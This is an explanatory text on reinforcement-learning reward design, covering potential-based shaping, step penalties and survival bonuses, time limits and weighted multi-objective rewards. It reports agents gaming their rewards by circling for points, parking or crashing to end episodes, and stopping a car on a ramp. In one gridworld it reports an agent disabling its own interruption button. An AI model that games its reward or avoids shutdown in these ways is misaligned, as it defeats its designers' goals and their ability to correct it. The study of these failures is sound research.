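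The result assumes that the score can move from any value to any other, and it requires every loop to have a total reward of exactly zero, which is stricter than a designer needs to prevent circling. A reward that adds 1 for each subgoal gained and subtracts 2 for each one lost isn't a difference of potentials, but no loop has a positive total under it. However, it could deter an agent from giving up a little progress to make more later. A difference of potentials avoids both problems when there is no discounting.

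### The race under three rewards

The designer of the ten-checkpoint race could fix this by rewarding each checkpoint, and the circuit by the start, only once per episode. Another fix is to make all these rewards potential-based. The potential would be the number of checkpoints the boat has passed in order, plus 3 when the boat is on the far side of the circuit, and it would be zero once the race is over. The finishing bonus would remain an ordinary reward of 10 points. At γ = 0.99, the returns are as follows.

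| Reward | Race directly | One circuit, then race | Circle forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pass pays | 9.7 | 10.4 | 13.5 |
| Each payment only once | 9.7 | 10.4 | 2.5 |
| Potential-based | 3.7 | 3.0 | 0 |

Giving the reward only once stops the endless circling and is easy to explain and program. But the best policy is now to make one pointless circuit before the race, because the circuit adds 2.5 points and the 20-step delay reduces the value of later rewards by only 1.8. Some designers would accept this, since a single detour is a much smaller fault than never finishing. On a course with a hundred such rewards, though, the boat might take a very long time to finish. The agent's observations also need to include which rewards it has already received. Otherwise, two situations that look identical to it will give different rewards.

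Under potential-based shaping, the boat races directly to the finish for any positive finishing bonus, because only the bonus distinguishes one policy from another. The boat gains a little less than 1 point at each of the first nine checkpoints, and on the steps between them it loses a small amount that grows with its potential. On the last step it receives the bonus of 10 but loses the 9 points of potential it had built up, so its net reward for crossing the line is just 1 point. A designer who saw this in a log might well think the final reward too small and raise it, which would be harmless in this race but unnecessary.

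The two repairs are closely related. Without discounting, giving each reward only once is the same as potential-based shaping with a potential equal to the points collected so far, except that the boat keeps those points at the end, which is why it takes the detour.

### Where the guarantee stops

**The shaping formula has to use the agent's discount factor.** If the designer leaves out γ and uses the plain difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 gets an extra 0.01 × Φ(s′) on every step, which rewards it for staying in states with a high potential. In the race, a boat that has passed nine checkpoints should lose 0.09 points for each step it waits, but under the plain difference it loses nothing. If the finishing bonus is only 8, crossing the line adds 8 points and takes away 9, so the boat does better to stop just short of the finish and stay there. The circuit by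 the start also becomes worth about 1.4 points in total, because the boat gains 3 points early in each lap and loses them later, when they count for less.

The plain difference in potential is correct for Chen and colleagues, who add up rewards without discounting, but it is wrong when copied into a system that discounts. A designer could also make the opposite mistake by raising the agent's γ to 0.999 but leaving 0.99 in the shaping formula, which then penalizes the agent for being in a high-potential state.

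**Potential can be left over at the end of an episode.** Each step normally subtracts the potential that the previous step added. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that no step follows the last state, so its potential stays in the return. Training usually happens in episodes, and many end at a time limit or in a crash, where the potential may have any value. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) credits Grześ (2017) with showing that this leftover potential can change which policy is best, and with the remedy of setting the potential to zero in every final state.

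Suppose the finishing bonus in the race is 8, the episode stops after 100 steps, and the designer has set the potential to zero at the finish but not at the time limit. A boat that passes nine checkpoints and then waits for the time limit keeps its potential of 9, which is worth about 3.3 after discounting. Finishing on the hundredth step is worth only 2.9, so the boat waits.

Even adding a seemingly harmless constant to all the potentials can change the agent's behaviour, although it doesn't change which states look better than others. According to *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, adding c to the potential of every state that doesn't end the episode lowers the total by c if the episode reaches an end state, but by only c(1 − γᵀ) if it runs into a time limit of T steps. With c = 10, γ = 0.99 and T = 100, running out of time gains 3.7 points relative to reaching an end state.

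*PhysEDA* shows how easy this condition is to overlook. The system works on electronic design, starting each episode with an empty layout and adding to it step by step. Its proof covers runs that start *and* end in the same state. The paper then notes that the shaping total depends only on the final layout, but the agent chooses that layout. Unless all final layouts have the same potential, the shaping total can change which of them scores best.

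Setting the final potential to zero also has a drawback. If the task gives a reward only for reaching the goal, every episode that ends without reaching it has the same return, however close the agent came. An algorithm that learns from individual steps can still learn from progress along the way, but one that compares whole episodes cannot. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* therefore keeps nonzero potentials at the end, giving up the guarantee for a stronger effect on learning speed.

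**The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning.** It concerns which policy is best, and an agent may take a long time to find that policy. A textbook from the University of Queensland cautions that potential-based shaping can slow learning as well as speed it up. For gridworlds, it suggests a potential that rises steadily as the agent gets closer to the goal. Such a potential can mislead the agent if a wall stands in the way.

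Designers may also find it hard to express what they know as a potential, because a potential describes states and their advice may be about actions, such as "turn right here". Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to solve this by having the agent learn a potential that reproduces any reward the designer writes. In their grid, points for moving right and down had trapped the naive agent, but after this conversion the same points helped the agent learn faster than one without advice. However, *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that Behboudian and colleagues (2022) later showed that the conversion can change the best policy. They proposed shrinking the shaping rewards to zero during training, so that the agent finishes training on the original reward.

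**Potential-based shaping can't fix a faulty base reward.** The theorem guarantees that this shaping preserves the base reward's ranking of policies, including any mistakes in it. The potential-based row of the table works because the 3 points for the circuit were added on top of the base reward, so the designer could rewrite them. If they are part of the base reward, circling is worth 13.5 and racing 9.7 before any shaping. Every potential function shifts both returns by the same amount, so circling stays ahead by 3.8.

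The CoastRunners agent was in this position, since the points for the targets were the game's own score. OpenAI could not have kept a boat that maximised its return out of the lagoon by adding a potential-based reward for progress around the course. To change the boat's behaviour, someone has to decide that the points for the targets are not part of the goal, and the theorem doesn't help with that decision.

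## When small penalties make quitting the best choice

The CoastRunners boat stayed in its lagoon because every extra lap added points. If every extra step takes points away, an agent may do best to end the episode as early as it can, even by crashing. Designers often include a small penalty per step to encourage speed. Leike and colleagues deduct 1 point per step in their gridworlds for this reason, and several of the worlds give 50 points for reaching a goal, which ends the episode. An agent that wanders until the limit of 100 steps loses 100 points, twice the reward for reaching the goal.

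### What a constant adds to the return

Suppose a designer adds the same number b to every reward. If an episode lasts T steps, its return changes by

$$b + \gamma b + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} b = b\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

or by bT without discounting. In a task that never ends, the change is b/(1 − γ) for every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. But if the agent can affect T, a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short episodes. At γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 per step takes 1 point from an episode that ends on its first step and about 63 from one that lasts 100 steps.

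A designer who reads rewards as ratings could easily miss this, because subtracting 1 from every rating doesn't change how the steps compare with each other. But steps after the end of an episode count as zero in the return, and the subtraction doesn't change those zeros. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that an idealised agent that knows exactly how its world works avoids certain death if all rewards are zero or more, and seeks death if all are negative. Shifting the range of rewards is enough to switch the agent between the two behaviours, because the reward for death stays at zero unless the designer sets it to something else.

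### A race in which crashing pays

Suppose a race has no discounting, each step carries a 1-point penalty, and finishing earns 100 points. A run lasts 100 steps whether or not the car finishes, while crashing immediately gives a total return of −50. A driver that finishes with probability p has an expected return of 100p − 100, which is better than crashing immediately only if p is above one half.

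The threshold is very sensitive to the step cost, because the agent pays it a hundred times.

| Cost per step | Return if the car always finishes | Return if it never finishes | Chance of finishing needed to beat a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75 | −25 | none |
| 0.5 | 50 | −50 | anything above 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −100 | above 50% |
| 1.25 | −25 | −125 | above 75% |
| 2 | −100 | −200 | crashing is always better |

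With a penalty of 2, the reward itself is wrong, because even a perfect driver does better by crashing. With a penalty of 1, a perfect driver does better by finishing, but an agent learning from scratch may still learn to crash. Suppose it finishes one run in a hundred at first. Its runs average −99, but when it crashes immediately it gets −50, so the learning algorithm reinforces crashing. Soon the agent crashes in almost every episode and hardly practices driving, so its chance of finishing stays near 1 percent. Even if it improved to 30 percent, driving would average −70, which is still worse than crashing.

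This trap is fairly simple to avoid if the designer can place the car anywhere on the track. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) mention the common practice of starting an agent near its goal and gradually moving the start further away. If the car starts 40 steps from the line and the run stops after 40 steps, the worst result of driving is −40, so driving is better than crashing even if the car never finishes. From 60 steps away, the car needs a 10 percent chance of finishing to make driving worthwhile, and it has probably reached that by then. Moving the start would not help if the penalty were 2 per step, because the full race would not be worth driving at all.

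### Training on nothing but a constant

The cleanest experiment on this effect comes from imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. In one family of methods, a neural network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and a formula turns D into a reward. One common formula, −log(1 − D), always gives a positive reward, while another, log D, always gives a negative one.

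Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested both formulas with the discriminator's output D fixed at 0.5. The agent then received +0.69 on every step under one formula and −0.69 under the other, whatever it did. A constant reward contains no information about the task, so the agent could improve its return only by making episodes longer or shorter. The table gives the success rates in five gridworlds, over three training runs with 20 test episodes each.

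| Gridworld | What ends an episode early | Success at +0.69 | Success at −0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Reaching the goal | 0% | 100% |
| DoorKey | Reaching the goal behind a locked door | 0% | 25% |
| GoToDoor | Opening any of four doors; only the red one counts | 0% | 38% |
| RedBlueDoors | Opening the blue door; counts only if the red one is already open | 0% | 0% |
| DistShift | Reaching the goal or touching lava | 0% | 65% |

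In the Empty world, the constant penalty produced perfect results even though nobody had told the agent the task. A designer who tested a reward only there might think it had taught the agent something. In RedBlueDoors the same penalty failed completely, presumably because going straight to the blue door is quicker than opening both. For GoToDoor, the paper's text gives a success rate of 25 percent rather than 38, and attributes it to the agent opening the nearest door.

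Quitting became less common but didn't disappear once the discriminator was switched back on. With the always-negative formula, the agents succeeded in 83 to 93 percent of episodes in the three worlds with a wrong exit. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for such algorithms, includes a pair of three-state worlds that test for a bias toward short or long episodes. The agent can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out or leave early, and every reward is +1 in one world and −1 in the other. An algorithm with either bias does well in one world and badly in the other.

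### A racing car that parked

Agents quit to escape risks as well as steady penalties. *TORCS Corkscrew Challenge*, a first-hand report on training a car in a racing simulator, describes a car that kept crashing at an S-shaped curve about 2,400 metres into a 3,600-metre track. Its developers replaced a flat crash penalty of 500 points with one of 200 points plus a tenth of the distance travelled in metres, which comes to 440 points at the curve. A separate rule ended the episode with a penalty of 10 points if the car stayed below 1 km/h for 150 steps, or three seconds.

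The car learned to drive normally until it approached a difficult section, then stop and wait for the episode to end. These "stuck" endings accounted for 62 percent of episodes, and the rest ended in crashes. According to the report, the car had about a 35 percent chance of getting through the curve after the new penalty. At those odds, it would lose an average of 286 points in crash penalties by driving on, compared with 10 for parking. To make up the difference, it would need to collect roughly 790 points beyond the curve each time it got through. The developers estimated that it earned about 2,000 points for speed over the first 2,400 metres. At that rate, it would have to drive about 950 of the remaining 1,200 metres to collect those 790 points, and it rarely got that far.

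The developers then ended the episode as soon as the car fell below 20 km/h, with the same penalty of 10. Stuck endings fell to 18 percent and average speed rose from 45 to 82 km/h. This improvement is surprising because the new rule makes quitting quicker without increasing the penalty. The final reward function also rewards speed above 30 km/h and adds 0.05 points for each step survived, so the stricter rule may not account for all of the improvement. Over the whole project, the car completed only 37 of 4,349 episodes.

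*Teaching Pac-Man the Value of Life*, a student project by Perez, describes an agent rewarded for eating pellets and ghosts and punished for getting caught and for living too long. In the first test, Pac-Man sat still until a ghost appeared, then ran straight at it. Perez gives no reward values, so we can't tell whether dying was the best policy or only the best an inexperienced agent could manage.

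### Bonuses that put off the finish

A small bonus per step has the opposite effect. Suppose finishing gives a reward of 100, γ is 0.99 and the car is one step from the line. Waiting one more step delays the reward, which reduces its discounted value by 1, but earns another bonus. If the bonus is even slightly more than 1, waiting is better at every step, so the car never crosses. Without discounting, and with a fixed time limit, any positive bonus makes it best to wait at the line and cross on the last permitted step.

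The same thing can happen when the reward perfectly separates good actions from bad ones. Jena and colleagues consider a discriminator that gives a reward of R for each action the expert would take and 0 for any other. An agent can copy the expert until one step before the goal, then alternate between a wrong action and a right one. It gives up the final R but gets R on every second step afterwards. This reward loop has a higher return than finishing whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.618, and at γ = 0.99 its return is about fifty times the reward for the final step.

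Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that an always-positive reward could ruin one task but help with another. With this reward, a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible failed completely, despite 600 human demonstrations. But on Hopper, a one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, an untrained discriminator that gave the same positive reward on every step got the agent to about a third of the expert's score. Staying upright is a large part of hopping, so the bias toward longer episodes helped there.

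For this reason, designers of walking robots add survival bonuses. *HuMBLE* (2026), a system for legged movement, includes a constant bonus to discourage early endings and keep the total reward positive. The size of the bonus matters. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) trains a simulated walker with bonuses of 0, 1 or 5 per step, then tests the resulting policies without the bonus. The walker trained with a bonus of 1 did best. With no bonus, it struggled to discover a basic gait, and with a bonus of 5, it exploited the bonus and neglected the other reward terms.

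An invented example shows how a large bonus can do this. Suppose walking earns 2 points per step on top of the bonus but carries a 1 percent risk of falling on each step, while standing still is safe. With γ = 0.99 and a bonus of 1, standing is worth 100 and walking about 151. With a bonus of 5, standing is worth 500 and walking only about 352, because a fall now loses much more.

### Making every episode the same length

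The most direct fix is to stop the agent from changing T. The simulator can do this by leaving the wreck on the track after a crash and deducting 1 point per step until step 100. An immediate crash in the race then loses 149 points instead of 50, while driving never loses more than 100, so even a hopeless driver does better by driving.

The computer spends up to 99 steps per episode simulating a wrecked car, which teaches the agent very little. The designer also has to stop the penalty when the car finishes. If the penalty continues after both crashes and finishes, it totals exactly 100 in every episode and no longer encourages speed, as with the step penalty in the gridworld boat race.

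Another gridworld from Leike and colleagues shows a less obvious drawback. On its way to the goal, the agent must cross a tile that has a 50 percent chance of interrupting it, which represents people switching a robot off. An interrupted agent stays where it is and loses 1 point per step until the episode ends. It therefore can't escape the step penalty by getting interrupted, but it now has a reason to prevent interruption. The policy with the highest return detours to press a button that disables the mechanism. Ending the episode at a return of zero would not make the agent indifferent to shutdown either because, as Leike and colleagues point out, it would gain by avoiding shutdown if it expected positive rewards and by seeking shutdown if it expected negative ones.

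### Handling time limits

Many training runs stop at a time limit that has nothing to do with the task. If the algorithm treats the limit as a real ending, it counts all later rewards as zero, and waiting for time to run out becomes another way to quit. Pardo and colleagues argue that if the limit is part of the task, the agent should observe how much time remains. If the limit is only a convenience for training, the algorithm should bootstrap, which means adding the estimated value of the final state to the last reward, as though the episode had continued.

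One experiment compares three agents on a small grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20. Each move loses 1 point, staying put loses nothing, and an episode lasts three steps. An ordinary agent always heads for the nearer goal, even when it can't arrive in time and only loses points by moving. An agent that observes the remaining time correctly quits in those cases by staying put. An agent trained with bootstrapping heads for the goal worth 50 from anywhere, which is right if the time limit is artificial.

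Each method has a drawback. A Hopper agent that could observe the time left in the episode learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which gained distance but made it fall over. That is useless if the robot is supposed to keep going. Bootstrapping worked much better for continued hopping. An agent trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps. But bootstrapping relies on accurate value estimates, so the agent has to explore widely, and Pardo and colleagues recommend varying its starting states.

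Neither method stops the driver from avoiding further penalties by crashing, because a crash really does end the episode. Bootstrapping can even strengthen the incentive to crash. At γ = 0.99, a driver that never finishes loses about 63 points in 100 steps. Bootstrapping also counts the steps beyond the limit, which raises the expected loss to 100, while an immediate crash still loses 50.

### Charging for the steps that an ending skips

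A designer can add the penalties for the missing steps all at once instead of simulating the wreck. In Kostrikov and colleagues' formula, the designer adds γr/(1 − γ) to the last reward, where r is the reward for each step in the end state. With a penalty of 1 point per step and γ = 0.99, this is −99, so the discounted step penalties total 100 points however early the car crashes. In a race with a fixed step limit and no discounting, the designer subtracts 1 point for each step left.

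If the charge of −99 applies to every ending, the charge and the step cost together are equivalent to potential-based shaping. The potential is 100 in every state except end states, where it is 0. An ordinary step then gives 0.99 × 100 − 100 = −1, and the last step gives −100, which is the usual −1 plus the charge of −99. By the theorem of Ng and colleagues, the step cost now has no effect on which policy is best, so it no longer encourages speed. To keep that incentive, the designer has to charge for crashes but not for finishes, which requires telling the two apart.

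In imitation learning, nobody specifies which endings are good and which are bad. Kostrikov and colleagues have the discriminator learn a reward for the end state, but Jena and colleagues object that it may then reward any ending, since the expert's episodes end too. Jena and colleagues tested their version of this method in three environments where an episode could end the wrong way. It succeeded in 26, 70 and 76 percent of episodes, less often than the always-negative reward formula. Unlike the original, their version learned only from data collected by its current policy, so this isn't quite a test of the original method.

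Jena and colleagues prefer a formula that gives positive rewards for expert-like actions and negative ones for the rest. Agents trained with it succeeded in 91 to 97 percent of episodes in the same worlds. Kostrikov and colleagues had already warned about this formula. Early in training, the discriminator can easily distinguish the agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative and the agent often learns to end the episode early. Jena and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this case, because it compares the expert with agents that can already copy nearly all of the expert's actions.

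A penalty for the missing steps can also be hard to learn from. Kostrikov and colleagues found that adding it as a single sum was "much less stable" than letting the algorithm work out the value of the end state step by step. The sum also depends on γ. If γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the penalty for a crash has to rise from 99 points to 999, or crashing early becomes the better choice again.

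## Several objectives added into one reward

A reward with a cost per step and a bonus for finishing already combines two objectives, speed and success. Designers who care about more things usually add more terms, and most of them combine the terms in a *weighted sum*, which multiplies each term by a weight and adds the results:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

The return is the same weighted sum, applied to each term's total over the run. So a term contributes its weight, times its typical size, times the number of times the agent receives it. The designer writes down only the weight, which can be a poor guide to the term's importance because the other two factors can matter far more.

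### What a weight buys

Suppose a simulated car drives for 1,000 steps with no discounting. Driving faster adds 0.1 points per step, and each collision subtracts 20. Over the whole run, driving faster adds 100 points, so it raises the agent's total reward as long as it causes fewer than five extra collisions. This is easy to miss because the penalty for one collision is 200 times the reward for one step of faster driving.

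The figure of 200 is an exchange rate. The agent will accept one collision in return for slightly more than 200 steps of faster driving, however long the run is. In a run of 10,000 steps, it will accept up to 49 extra collisions. A designer who wants no more than one extra collision per 100,000 steps has to set the penalty at about 10,000 points per collision. But with a penalty that large, an agent that still collides often while learning will get the most reward by standing still. Researchers have calculated exchange rates of this kind to audit published rewards for self-driving cars.

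A designer can overlook the typical size of a term just as easily. Suppose the 0.1 points come from driving 10 metres per second faster, with a weight of 0.01 on speed. The designer also penalises jerky steering, with a weight of 1.

| Term | Weight | Typical size | Times received | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra speed | 0.01 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Jerky steering | −1 | 0.02 | 1,000 | −20 |
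| One collision | −20 | 1 | 1 | −20 |

Speed contributes the most to the reward despite having the smallest weight. If a programmer changes the simulator's speed readings to kilometres per hour without changing the weights, the gain rises to 360 points and the agent will accept 17 extra collisions.

*A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) avoids this dependence on scale by having the designer set how much each objective may influence each policy update, instead of weighting the rewards. A simpler remedy is to standardise each reward by dividing it by its spread across a batch of runs before applying the weights. But *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) shows that this replaces the designer's weights with new ones, each proportional to the original weight divided by that reward's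 current spread.

For example, suppose speed and safety have equal weights, and across the batch the speed totals vary by about 50 points and the safety totals by about 10. Standardising gives speed one-sixth of the effective weight and safety five-sixths. Later in training, all the runs are about equally fast, so the spread in speed falls to 5 points and speed gets two-thirds of the weight. The trade-off between speed and safety has changed by a factor of ten because the agent's behaviour changed. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds a related problem in language models trained on several rewards at once, where fixed weighted sums can lead to shortcuts even when each reward is valid.

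### Misweighting in experiments

Skalse and colleagues believe that *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was the first peer-reviewed study focused on reward hacking. Its four simulated tasks were controlling some of the cars in highway traffic, setting social-distancing rules during an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards for these tasks, trained agents on them and scored the agents on a separate true reward. They also varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

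Pan and colleagues call a proxy *misweighted* if it covers the same things as the true reward but gives them different relative importance. A proxy has an *ontological* error if it measures the same concept in a different way, such as using average speed to represent commuting time. It has a *scope* error if it measures only part of the domain, such as traffic on highways but not on local streets. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) still uses these classes.

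| Class of error | Proxies tested | True reward fell with larger networks | Fall was sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ontological | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Of the four misweighted proxies, only the one that penalised lane changes too little failed this test. The other three penalised acceleration, health costs or jerky flying too little, but larger networks trained on them did no worse on the true reward.

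The table probably understates how serious misweighting is, even though it looks like the mildest error here. When Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer on the misweighted Riverraid reward, its true reward first rose and then fell while its proxy reward kept climbing. Separately, one of them labelled trained policies as acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards. For the two misweighted traffic rewards, 7 of 10 and 9 of 12 policies were labelled problematic, so a reward can give poor results even if the results don't get steadily worse as networks grow.

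The classes also overlap. Pan and colleagues count one epidemic proxy as an ontological error because it ignores political cost, but it is equally a weighted sum with one weight set to zero. They also chose how far to shift each weight, so larger shifts might have done more damage.

### Why behaviour can change suddenly

The clearest sudden change came in a traffic simulation where cars merge onto a highway. The proxy rewarded high average speed, while the true reward was based on short commutes. Agents with small networks merged their car, which slowed the cars behind it a little. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. One stationary car lowered the average speed less than merging did, because there were far more cars on the highway. But the average commute grew much longer, because the passengers in the stopped car never arrived.

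This was an ontological error, but a wrong weight can cause the same kind of jump. In the driving example, suppose an unskilled agent would have eight extra collisions if it drove fast. It would gain 100 points and lose 160, so it drives slowly and has none. With more training, it could drive fast with only four extra collisions, gaining 100 points and losing 80, so it speeds up. Its extra collisions go from zero to four because it has become a better driver. The earlier runs would have given the designer no warning, since they contained no extra collisions.

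A strong correlation between the proxy and the true reward offers little assurance against reward hacking. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs of each policy and found reward hacking even where it was clearly positive. They also tried to detect problematic policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted, usually smaller network. On the two misweighted traffic rewards, their best detectors gave a problematic policy a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one 81 and 89 percent of the time. But each detector scored below 60 percent on at least one of the five tasks, and guessing would score 50 percent.

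These experiments are several years old and used tiny networks, including a trusted policy with a single hidden layer of four units. They show that the problem can appear suddenly as capability grows, but not how often this happens in modern systems.

### Why nearly right weights still conflict

Skalse and colleagues' theorem on hackable rewards shows that getting the weights roughly right is not enough to rule out reward hacking when every policy is possible.

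Suppose the designer thinks a collision is as bad as losing 25 points, but the proxy subtracts only 20. Under either reward, fast driving gains 100 points before collisions are counted. It is a net gain under both rewards if it causes fewer than four extra collisions, and a net loss under both if it causes more than five. Between four and five, the two rewards disagree. At an average of 4.4 extra collisions, for example, fast driving gains 12 points under the proxy and loses 10 under the true reward. Raising the proxy's penalty to 24 narrows the range of disagreement to between 4 and about 4.17 collisions, but the range disappears only when the penalty is exactly 25.

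The general proof uses the fact that return is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state. If we plot every policy as a point using these counts as coordinates, policies with equal returns lie on a flat surface whose tilt depends on the rewards. Changing one weight changes the tilt, so moving in some directions raises the return under one set of weights and lowers it under the other. If policies fill a region in every direction, some pair of policies differs along one of these directions. Doubling every weight is harmless because it leaves the tilt unchanged.

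Skalse and colleagues show that it doesn't help to consider only policies that score almost as well as possible on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic policies, because both sets still contain a filled region of this kind.

A wrong weight matters less when the agent can reach only a few policies. Suppose the car can drive slowly, drive fast and carefully with two extra collisions, or drive fast and recklessly with six. Any collision penalty between about 17 and 50 points ranks careful driving first, slow driving second and reckless driving last. The designer's 20 and the true 25 both fall inside this range, so the wrong weight does no harm.

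If the car can also choose at random before each run, driving recklessly 60 percent of the time and carefully the rest, it averages 4.4 collisions. The two rewards then again rank this mixture and slow driving in opposite orders. But training would not favor the mixture, because always driving carefully scores higher under both rewards. Skalse and colleagues likewise write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

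They also prove that for any finite set of policies that don't all have the same visit counts, every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. In their example of a robot cleaning three rooms, suppose the true values are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen. A proxy that gives 1 for each room never reverses the true ranking. If the kitchen were worth more than 2.5, cleaning it alone would be better than cleaning the other two rooms, but the proxy would still rank it lower.

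A designer needs to know which policies an agent can reach, which depends on the algorithm, the network and the length of training. Weights that worked for a weak agent therefore need rechecking for a stronger one.

### Balanced outcomes that no weights select

In the cases so far, the designer missed a correct set of weights, but sometimes none exists. Suppose three behaviours score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two objectives, and the designer wants the balanced third one. With a weight of w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, their totals are w, 1 − w and 0.4. At least one of the first two totals is always 0.5 or more, so the third behaviour never has the highest total. If it scored (0.6, 0.6), it would have the highest total for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

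*Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns that weighted sums tend to pick extreme solutions, which is a problem when nobody knows in advance what trade-offs are available. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested this on a version of Deep-Sea Treasure, a benchmark in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. The weighted-sum method failed to find the solutions between the extremes, even with eleven settings of the weights.

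A reasonable objection to the three-behaviour example is that an agent that tosses a coin between the first two behaviours averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats (0.4, 0.4) on both objectives. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the achievable averages as a convex shape whose corners are deterministic policies, so mixing those policies can achieve any average between them. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that if agents may act at random, weighted sums can reach every policy that no other policy beats on all objectives at once.

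If only averages matter, the weighted sum correctly rules out (0.4, 0.4). But designers often want balance within each run. A delivery robot that is fast and careless on half its trips and careful but useless on the rest has a good average, but its owner would probably prefer one that is mediocre at both speed and care on every trip.

A weighted sum may be unable to pick out the right policy even when only averages matter. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a base and two sites to monitor. From the base the agent must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It should spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Tossing a fair coin at every step is optimal, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each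 place.

If the agent earns 1 point for each step at the base, no weights for the two sites make it prefer the split that the designer asked for. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base whenever it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the sites. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays at that site forever. If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same, so the coin-tossing policy does no better than standing at one site forever, just as laps and dithering tied in the gridworld boat race.

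*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes an alternative called Chebyshev scalarisation. The designer picks an ideal outcome, such as (1, 1), and minimises the largest weighted shortfall from it. With weights of one half, this shortfall is 0.5 for each of the two extreme behaviours and 0.3 for (0.4, 0.4), so the balanced behaviour scores best.

*GraphAllocBench* (2026) found that a smoothed version of Chebyshev scalarisation was the most robust method on problems where weighted sums do badly. But the designer rarely knows the ideal outcome and has to estimate it during training. The score also depends on the totals for the whole run, so a programmer can't simply assign it step by step. In the Deep-Sea Treasure test, Chebyshev scalarisation produced a more varied set of solutions than the weighted sum but lost some of them as training continued.

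### Limits instead of weights

A designer can also keep one objective as the reward and put limits on the others. In the driving example, the agent would maximise speed with a limit of one collision per 100,000 steps. The designer then doesn't have to guess how many points a collision is worth.

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) shows how hard that guess can be. The agent, a stand-in for a video-game character, had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 percent of the time, staying off lava 99 percent of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99 percent of the time. The researchers first tried penalties, testing seven sizes for each, from a tenth to ten times the main reward's scale.

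With only the marker requirement, all seven penalties produced agents that met it, and several of those agents also did well on the main task. Adding the lava requirement gave 49 combinations of penalties, two of which produced an agent that met both requirements and navigated well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations produced an agent that met them all and navigated well.

Roy and colleagues then stated the requirements directly as limits. The usual algorithm still computes a weighted sum, but it adjusts the weights itself. The weight on a limit rises if the agent breaks it and falls once the agent is safely within it, so the agent can then concentrate on the rest of the task. The designer specifies only a frequency, which is easier to understand than a number of points and doesn't depend on the length of the episode.

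This worked for each requirement separately. With five at once, the agent met them all but never learned to reach the goal. It had settled on some trivial behaviour that it couldn't easily improve without breaking a requirement. Roy and colleagues fixed this by adding a sixth requirement, to reach the goal in 99 percent of episodes. The agent learned even faster when pressure to meet this requirement also increased the weight on the main reward. The comparison with the penalty search slightly favours this method, because its agents trained for 10 million steps and those in the search for only 3 million each.

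Limits that an agent cannot meet cause a separate problem. When Roy and colleagues told an agent never to touch the ground, the weight on that limit kept growing until learning failed. They solved this by making all the weights sum to one. But with many limits in force, this leaves little weight for the main reward, which is partly why the five-limit agent got stuck.

A limit can also express preferences that a fixed reward can't. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that limits can violate the independence axiom, which holds that mixing two options equally with the same third option shouldn't reverse a preference between them. Suppose an agent wants as much of one reward as possible while keeping the average of a second at zero or above. Plan A yields (1, −1) and plan B yields (0, 0), so the agent has to choose B. Now suppose it follows a third plan, which yields (0, 1), half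 the time. Following A for the other half gives an average of (0.5, 0), and following B gives (0, 0.5). Both averages are within the limit, so the agent now prefers A. Maximising the average of a single reward could not produce this reversal.

But an algorithm that adjusts weights may never settle on a policy that stays within the limits. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that in the monitoring example, the weights keep rising and falling, and the agent keeps switching between staying at one place and leaving it. No single policy spends a third of its time in each place, though the sequence of policies as a whole does. A designer who stopped training and deployed the latest policy might get an agent that stays at one site forever.

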